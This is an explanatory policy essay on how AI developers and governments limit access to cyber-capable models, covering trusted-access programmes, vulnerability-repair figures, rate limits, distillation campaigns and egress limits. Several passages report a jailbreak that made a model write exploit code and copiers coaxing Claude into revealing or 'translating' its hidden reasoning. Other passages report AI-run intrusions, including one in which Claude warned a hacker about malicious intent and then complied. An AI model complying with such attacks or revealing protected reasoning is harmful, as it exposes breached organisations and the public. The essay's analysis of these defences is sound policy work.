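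### The June 2026 restrictions

In late April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the security model GPT-5.5-Cyber would also go only to approved users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026). This arrangement is usually called trusted access. A company checks users' identity and purpose, then gives those who pass stronger or less restricted capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

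On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later, the company released its next model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block most security work. Only selected Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

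Three days later, both models were offline. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

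Access then came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations announced |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | General public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | About 100 companies and federal agencies |
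| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | General public |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | General public |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 | Claude Enterprise customers, through a code scanner |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted applicants, in three tiers |

The figure of 100 for Mythos 5 comes from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI limited the release of its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that OpenAI had named none of the roughly 20 customers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Sol while those customers used it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). The general release came 13 days after the limited one.

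The August step used a different kind of limit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting people give the model instructions directly. In Claude Security, the company's code scanner, customers choose code to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot talk to Mythos 5 or ask it for an exploit. The scanner is meant for code that customers own, but anyone can copy open-source code into their own repository, and a list of its unrepaired flaws would also interest an attacker. Anthropic therefore still has to know something about its customers.

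### The dispute over the government's restrictions

The directive contained no details of the danger. Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's security team reportedly took the finding to the White House. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible.

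Officials had some reason to be nervous. On 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a public release of such a model would need, and it released Fable 5 seven days later. The company says that it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and that outside testers, including the US government and the UK institute, spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, but officials who had read the earlier statement could still reasonably wonder what had changed in a week.

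The critics had the better case on the Amazon finding. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. Anthropic reported from its own tests that three other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Stamos works for an AI security company, but others can easily check the claim.

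If those models were all available, taking Fable 5 offline did almost nothing to stop anyone from doing what Amazon had done. The government's best reply would be that someone who has got past a filter once may do so again and reach abilities that other models lack. On 12 June, officials could not be sure that this jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that every developer's safeguards are open to narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The company did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

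The remedy was also narrow. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that the filter would interrupt harmless programming work more often. The more powerful Mythos 5 returned to its selected users five days before Fable 5 returned to the public.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were choosing "company by company" without law or oversight. OpenAI complied but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the norm, because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as attackers. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, but agencies had not yet worked out how it would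 run. OpenAI accepted a temporary limit of 20 customers for Sol as the quickest route to a general release.

### How long defenders had

How much time Glasswing gave defenders depends on what counts as a comparable model. The security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that defenders got any head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let outsiders judge.

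He has a point about finding flaws, and Anthropic concedes part of it. The company's May progress report, part of *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, although they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The UK institute's results support the distinction. It measured how far a model could carry an attack, and Mythos Preview got clearly further than Opus 4.6. Even at carrying out attacks, its lead over competitors may have been small. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated in February 2026 that AI cyber ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend substantially.

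For building exploits, either of two release dates could be used. Fable 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview, with its security abilities mostly blocked, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public 93 days after Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, while producing about a third as much text. Sol also had safeguards. In OpenAI's tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

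So defenders had about three months before the public could use a rival model of similar strength. That rival still had filters, and an attacker would prefer a model without them. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027, eight to fourteen months after Glasswing began. A six-month lag like GPT-2's would have ended in October 2026. The fairest estimate is that defenders had a lead of three months over people who use commercial models as sold, and perhaps six months or more over people who need an unfiltered one.

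Some developers thought even a short delay was worthwhile. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) took seriously Anthropic's claim that the software industry needed time to prepare.

### How much they repaired

Most of the repair work is not public, because companies fix their own products without announcing each flaw. Outsiders can follow the repairs to open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software, reports flaws to the maintainers, and publishes running totals. Openwall (2026) preserved the May figures for reports and repairs, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

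| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the public ledger | Not given | 202 | 217 |

The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). If maintainers worked at a steady rate between May and September, they had patched around 250 of the reported flaws by 9 July, when Sol became public.

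Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been the programme's most persistent critic. His November review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), used the bottom row of the table and found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in two months but only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says Garrity counted 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

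The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the review with the dashboard and found that Anthropic's total of 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, while only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Neither number includes what partners repaired in their own products. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in May that partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but did not say how many they had repaired.

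Even the higher figure is only 12% of what Anthropic had reported. At the average rate since April, about 90 repairs a month, maintainers would need more than four years to work through the remaining 4,458 reports. Not every report describes a flaw worth repairing, but even if only half do, clearing the backlog would still take two years, far longer than any likely lead over open-weight models.

Many reports turn out to be false or trivial. Anthropic has sent reports on curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices. Of the 34 that were public by early November, 19 did not describe a vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still awaiting assessment. Anthropic states that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked were genuine. It had sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, and warns that these may include false alarms.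 Claude also rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among flaws that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

There were too few people to check and repair the flaws, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The May update also says that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These customers were repairing their own code, so they didn't need anyone else's approval. By 22 May, more than six weeks after Glasswing began, restricted access to a stronger model had led to 97 known repairs in open-source projects. A longer head start would have helped maintainers somewhat, but more staff would probably have helped them more.

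Garrity also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that the project worked, since the aim was to repair flaws before anyone used them. Anthropic seems to expect less time for such repairs in future. Starting in January 2027, it plans to publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of its previous standard of 90, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

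### When attackers apply

Admitting a random thousand out of a million users would cut expected harm a thousandfold, but attackers try harder than most people to get into a model famous for hacking. Suppose that 100 of the million would use it for attacks, that all 100 apply for one of the thousand places, and that the checks wrongly pass 5% of them. Five attackers get in. The model still has only 1,000 users, but the number of attackers has fallen twentyfold instead of a thousandfold. In general:

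expected harm = a × v × s

Here *a* is the number of attackers who apply, *v* is the chance that an attacker passes the checks, and *s* is the average harm done by those who pass. The formula does not include the number of honest users, so turning away another ten thousand of them would make the user cap look stricter without changing the harm.

The last term can also rise. Attackers who pass the checks are likely to have a convincing company behind them or a real job in security, and they may be more skilled than those who fail. If the five who got in would have caused half the damage without the checks, the checks have only halved the expected harm.

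Posing as a defender is fairly easy in this field because attackers and defenders do such similar work. A thief and a security tester hired by a bank both look for a way into its systems and prove that it works. OpenAI acknowledges that defensive and offensive activity "can initially look similar", and it looks for patterns across an account's conversations as well as judging single requests. Checking an organisation also reveals little about its individual employees and contractors, as the intrusion on 7 April showed.

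The first Glasswing partners were easy to check because they were well-known organisations such as Microsoft. But Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Its programme for vetted security workers took over Glasswing's role in October, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that customers on any paid plan, including individual subscriptions, can apply. Small consultancies and lone researchers are harder to vet than Microsoft, and far more of them will apply. Keeping them out would also do harm, because many of them maintain the software that most needs repair.

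Vetting, however careful, does not cap the damage from one mistake. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on any one of most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Those people are not Mythos users, so they fall outside a limit on its users.

### Reach in European rules

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses the number of users as a sign of risk. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties under the Act, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can place a model in that class based on criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is reach, and the annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

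A developer may exceed the threshold, but doing so triggers duties. The threshold makes sense as a measure of how many businesses would suffer if a popular model failed, but it would be a poor guide to misuse. Mythos Preview began with about fifty organisations worldwide, or 0.5% of the threshold, when governments were already treating it as a security concern. The annex's criteria also include a model's abilities and the computing power used to train it, so a small user base does not exempt a developer.

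The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. Companies may follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under staged access, a developer might open an API to vetted users first, widen access as monitoring results come in, or withhold the weights at the start. Anthropic's handling of Mythos closely fits that description. The code lets the developer decide how quickly to widen access and to how many users, and neither the code nor Annex XIII of the Act sets a maximum.

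## Distillation campaigns and limits on queries

Anthropic chose the organisations that could use Mythos Preview, but it sells most of its models to anyone in the countries it serves who can pay. For these models it relies partly on query caps. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fake accounts to copy American models.

### How a rate limit works

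Anthropic's API enforces its limits with a rule called a token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for customers. Imagine a bucket that holds ten permits and gains one every second until it is full. Each request uses up a permit. A customer who has sent nothing for a while can make ten requests at once, but the server rejects the eleventh. Five seconds later the bucket has five permits again. If B is the size of the bucket and r is the number of permits added per second, then in any period of t seconds:

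requests ≤ B + r × t

This customer can make at most 10 + 86,400 = 86,410 requests in a day. The bucket's size therefore matters for short bursts but hardly at all over longer periods.

Anthropic sets separate limits per minute for requests, input tokens and output tokens, and sorts customers into tiers. These are its standard limits for the Claude Opus 4 models, which several of the copying campaigns targeted:

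| Tier | Requests per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 400,000 | $500 |
| Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Custom | By arrangement | By arrangement | None |

New customers may begin below the Start tier until they build up a history. Anthropic then moves them up automatically as they use the API, and they can also ask for higher limits.

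The guide lists no daily limit. At the maximum rate of 1,000 requests a minute, a Start customer could send 1.44 million a day, but would soon reach the $500 spending cap. If each request and its answer cost five cents, $500 would cover 10,000 requests, or ten minutes' use at that rate.

Anthropic says the limits are meant to manage capacity, share it fairly, protect customers from accidental overspending, and prevent abuse. The counting rules mostly suit capacity management. For instance, input that the system has recently processed and stored does not count, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80% of them are repeats. This exemption makes sense for limiting computing load, because repeated text takes little computation to process, but it is unrelated to how much a customer could learn from the answers.

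### 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. But a competitor can also distil a developer's model by buying answers through the API. The student can then run without any of the teacher's limits, just as a leaked model can.

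In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude this way. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid such copying. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. The companies wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

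The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. At the current Start limit, one account could send that many requests in 40 seconds. Anthropic's limits may have been different in February, and some of the accounts were on other companies' cloud platforms. Still, the copiers evidently preferred to spread their requests thinly across accounts, and a modest query cap would not have hindered them.

A stricter cap would have made them open more accounts. If a copier wants Q exchanges and each account can supply c of them before reaching its limit, then:

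accounts needed = Q / c

With Q at 16 million and c at 670, the answer is about 24,000. If a fake account costs *a* dollars to open and each exchange costs *p* dollars, the whole campaign costs:

total cost = (Q / c) × a + Q × p

Suppose an account costs $5 to open and an exchange costs five cents. A campaign of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts would then cost $800,000 for the exchanges and $120,000 for the accounts, or $920,000 in total. Limiting each account to 100 exchanges would raise the number of accounts needed to 160,000 and the total cost to $1.6 million. A company that can afford to train a large model can probably afford that too, but many honest programmers would use up 100 exchanges in a few days.

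With this cap, copying more requires more accounts, but the total has no limit because the copier decides how many accounts to open. Australia's 2016 rules, by contrast, limited the number of clients to 100.

Making accounts harder to open would help more than lowering the query limit on each one. If Anthropic checked identities so thoroughly that each fake account cost $500, 24,000 would cost $12 million. Anthropic does ask users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve. But identity checks at sign-up offer little protection against stolen accounts, whose real owners may already have passed them.

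### The larger campaigns and the market in resold access

The February campaigns turned out to be small. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed further copying to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
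| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account, one every 100 seconds. Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts in ten days, fewer than six per account per day. Any limit strict enough to stop an account at Moonshot's pace would make the product useless to ordinary customers.

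Banning accounts one at a time did not end the campaigns either. In February, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba had a second pool ready.

Companies can get so many accounts because resellers specialise in supplying them. These proxy services, also called "transfer stations", sell access to Claude and other American models where the developers do not offer it. They open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and use API keys (the passwords programs use to connect) stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Hackers and other criminals can buy access from similar services.

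Some resellers also record every conversation and sell the transcripts. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had trained on transcripts it bought from such vendors. A company that buys transcripts can get training data without sending any queries itself. The users who sent the queries may all have stayed within their limits, in which case a query cap would not prevent this.

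Other companies collected transcripts themselves. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to it to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek also forwarded customers' requests. Those customers probably did not know that an American company was receiving their data, which included internal company documents and working passwords. The copying therefore also harmed people who had not chosen to use Claude.

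### The accusations from Washington and OpenAI

In September, the US government made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known internationally as Z.AI) in a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" (2026). The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described software that automatically switches routes when a provider blocks one, and premium subscriptions that the companies bought in bulk and shared among teams of developers.

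The agencies advised developers to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and to share what they find with cloud providers and each other. They did not recommend lower query caps, but they did suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. This could work without the copier noticing, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers and might not notice either.

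On 30 September, OpenAI followed with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

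Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected users could access. That suggests user caps protect a model from copying better than query caps do. But the agencies reported that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, to train its Kimi K3. Anthropic found in experiments that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A copier may therefore acquire some of the abilities Anthropic withheld from the public without using Mythos 5 itself.

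### How Anthropic cut the copying by 90% or more

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quoted a narrower version of the result, that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens".

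Reasoning tokens, the notes a model writes to itself while working on a problem, are valuable to a copier because they contain the intermediate steps as well as the answer. 许 reports results from Anthropic's tests in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of the same reasoning scored 71.8%. So hiding the full reasoning makes the copy noticeably worse, but a copier can still learn a good deal from summaries.

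Anthropic sends Claude's reasoning to API customers in encrypted form. Customers cannot read it but must send it back with their next message so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the encrypted reasoning, opening a new conversation and persuading Claude to write it out in full. Others asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into another language. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

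The most important new defence, which Anthropic calls preserved thinking, makes that trick harder. The API checks that encrypted reasoning comes back with exactly the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the customer gets an error or can choose to continue without the old reasoning. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* adds that on four recent models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. On those models, a copier can no longer take encrypted reasoning from a banned account and decode it with a new one, which was one of the main advantages of having thousands of accounts.

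The rule has a large gap, though. It applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and two smaller models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because most of the abuse came from them, but exempting older accounts makes them more valuable to thieves and resellers.

A second defence is a classifier, a program that blocks requests that look like attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that it wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless request in a thousand. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests where the classifier is that accurate. It also bans accounts faster, in some cases less than two hours after an attack begins, and lowers the usage limit for accounts that keep trying.

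Lower limits for repeat offenders are the only part of this that resembles a plain query cap, but Anthropic imposes them only on accounts that have already behaved suspiciously. To cut copying by 90% with a plain cap, Anthropic would have to reduce every customer's allowance to a tenth, and the copiers could undo that by opening ten times as many accounts.

Fast bans have a stronger effect. At Alibaba's peak rate of 860 exchanges a day, an account that lasts two hours yields about 70. Collecting 151 million exchanges at that rate would take more than 2 million accounts instead of several thousand. The copier could run each account faster, but the agencies told developers to look for sudden heavy use. Fast bans also make an ordinary rate limit more useful, since it restricts how much an account can take before somebody notices.

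OpenAI has also concentrated on hidden reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract this reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts succeeded independently, a copier would need an average of 500 attempts per success, up from about two. But an attacker who finds a technique that works will reuse it, as the company with the 12,000 test requests did, so the average success rate may make the defence look stronger than it is.

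These defences burden honest customers. O'Shei, a software blogger, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong. Anthropic's rule forced some developers to rewrite their software. The company says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers, who were paying for trillions of tokens.

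Even a 99% reduction is not a bound. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, and ten per cent is 15 million, nearly as many as in all three February campaigns combined. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the reduction in reasoning tokens, not exchanges. Anthropic can also measure only the copying it detects, and copiers can switch to other models. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

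### How much the copying helped

The value of these defences depends on how much of their progress Chinese developers owe to distillation, and people disagree sharply about that. The US agencies call distillation the "core" of the developers' strategy. Anthropic made a slightly weaker claim in February, that the developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry said the allegations lacked any factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations when the business technology site TechInformed covered them.

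Many American commentators were unsympathetic to Anthropic for a different reason, accusing it of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries for training. The charge is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the copying happened or how well it worked.

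Two independent experts are more cautious than the agencies. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation, but that distillation was "far from the only factor" in their progress. Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argued that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models further.

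The volume of data is a poor guide to its value. If each of the 16 million exchanges in February produced 2,000 tokens, they totaled 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 460 times as many. But most of V3's training data was ordinary text, which teaches a model language and general knowledge. A much smaller set of worked examples can teach it to reason. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes giving smaller models strong reasoning skills with about 800,000 selected examples. By that standard, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February were too few to explain much, but the 12.1 million in July could matter a great deal.

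The R1 result also makes the 90% reduction less reassuring. A company that loses 90% of its 16 million exchanges still has 1.6 million, twice as many as DeepSeek used. The first examples probably improve a student model more than later ones, so cutting the data by 90% is likely to reduce the benefit by less than that.

The agencies' evidence for calling distillation the core of the strategy has an obvious weakness in its dates. They write that DeepSeek took data from American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models they list include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek may have used these two models for later versions, but it cannot have used them for the original R1, which it released in January 2025.

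Anthropic gives more detailed evidence. It describes the software that companies built to turn Claude's answers into training data, and says that Alibaba used the results in three generations of its Qwen models. This is good evidence that the companies valued the data. Measuring how much it helped would require training the same model with and without it, which only the companies could do. Toner's position best fits what is known: distillation was probably a real help to these companies, but nobody has shown that they would have been far behind without it. If so, stopping all distillation would lengthen the lag before comparable open-weight models appear, but would not prevent them from appearing.

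### A limit on data leaving the servers

A different kind of volume limit, called an egress limit, comes closer to setting a maximum. It restricts how fast data can leave the computer systems that hold a model's weights, whose theft would give a rival the entire model at once. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had begun using such a limit. The limit relies on the weights of a large model being far larger than the text answers customers receive.

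Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, the size of a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, and the servers can send out at most 20 gigabytes a day. Two million answers a day, each with 2,000 tokens of about four bytes, come to 16 gigabytes, so the limit leaves room for honest customers. A thief who had broken in and somehow used the entire allowance would still need 50 days to copy the file. In general:

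data stolen ≤ daily limit × days until someone stops the theft

If the security team notices the theft after a week, the thief has at most 140 gigabytes, or 14% of the file, which is not enough to run the model.

Unlike a query cap, this limit counts the data the thief is trying to take. It also applies to the total traffic leaving the servers, so opening another thousand accounts gains the thief nothing. Anthropic described its first version as preliminary. It expected eventually to set the rate so low that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who otherwise had extensive control of its systems.

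The limit still bounds the loss only if someone notices the theft in time, since a thief who goes undetected for 50 days gets all the weights. Compression cuts that to 25 days, because storing each parameter in half a byte halves the file, though it makes the model slightly worse. An intruder with administrator privileges might raise the limit, as the prepaid-card hackers did. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a hard drive, and every other data centre that holds the weights needs its own limit.

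It does not prevent distillation either. At 2,000 tokens each, the answers in all three February campaigns would come to about 128 gigabytes of text, as much as the servers in this example normally send out in eight days.

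## How few accounts and queries serious misuse needs

To copy Claude, Alibaba needed millions of answers and had to keep replacing the accounts that Anthropic banned. Other kinds of misuse need far fewer answers and accounts. A query cap reduces everyone's use, but it reduces harm by the same proportion only if harm is proportional to use. The main objection to such caps is that one user, or even one answer, can account for a far larger share of the harm than of the use.

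In its strong form, the objection is that the answer to a single query can let someone cause a disaster. No usable cap can prevent this, because every customer gets at least one answer. The weak form is that a few accounts can be enough, although they may send hundreds or thousands of queries over several weeks. A cap might slow down people who need that many answers, and the provider might notice them because they have to keep coming back.

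The weak form is fairly easy to test because investigators have documented several computer intrusions by individuals and small groups. The usual example for the strong form is a biological weapon, and two studies published in 2026 measured how much AI models help people without training in biology.

### Four intrusions

| Reported | Attacker | Known volume of use | Duration | Organisations breached |
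|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | One criminal | Not given | About a month | At least 17 |
| November 2025 | A state-linked group | Thousands of requests at the peak | Not given | A few of about 30 targets |
| February 2026 | One hacker | 1,088 prompts | About seven weeks | At least nine |
| September 2026 | One political activist | Not given | A month | At least 14 of 42 targets |

The criminal in the August 2025 case used Claude to steal data from healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, then threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic discovered the operation, banned the accounts and passed technical details to the authorities.

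Anthropic also found the espionage campaign, in mid-September 2025. The company described it as the first documented case of spying carried out largely by AI, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, often sending several requests a second, while people stepped in for only a handful of decisions, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The attackers got into only a small number of their 30 targets, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach*.

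The Mexican case has the best figures because an outside company, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security, investigated it. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that Gambit counted 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, which produced 5,317 commands. According to Claims Journal (2026), the hacker took 150 gigabytes of government data, including voter records, employees' login details and material relating to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the taxpayer figure must include businesses or duplicates. Early reports said the campaign lasted about a month, but Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) dates it from late December to mid-February.

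Claude warned the hacker about malicious intent but eventually complied, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved.

Anthropic has not said how many accounts the attackers used in any of these cases. A lone attacker may still have used many accounts, since the copiers ran thousands. But one account could have been enough in the Mexican case. Even if each of the 5,317 commands needed its own request, an account at Anthropic's current Start limit could send them all in under six minutes. Alibaba's copying campaign used about 140,000 times as many exchanges as the Mexican case.

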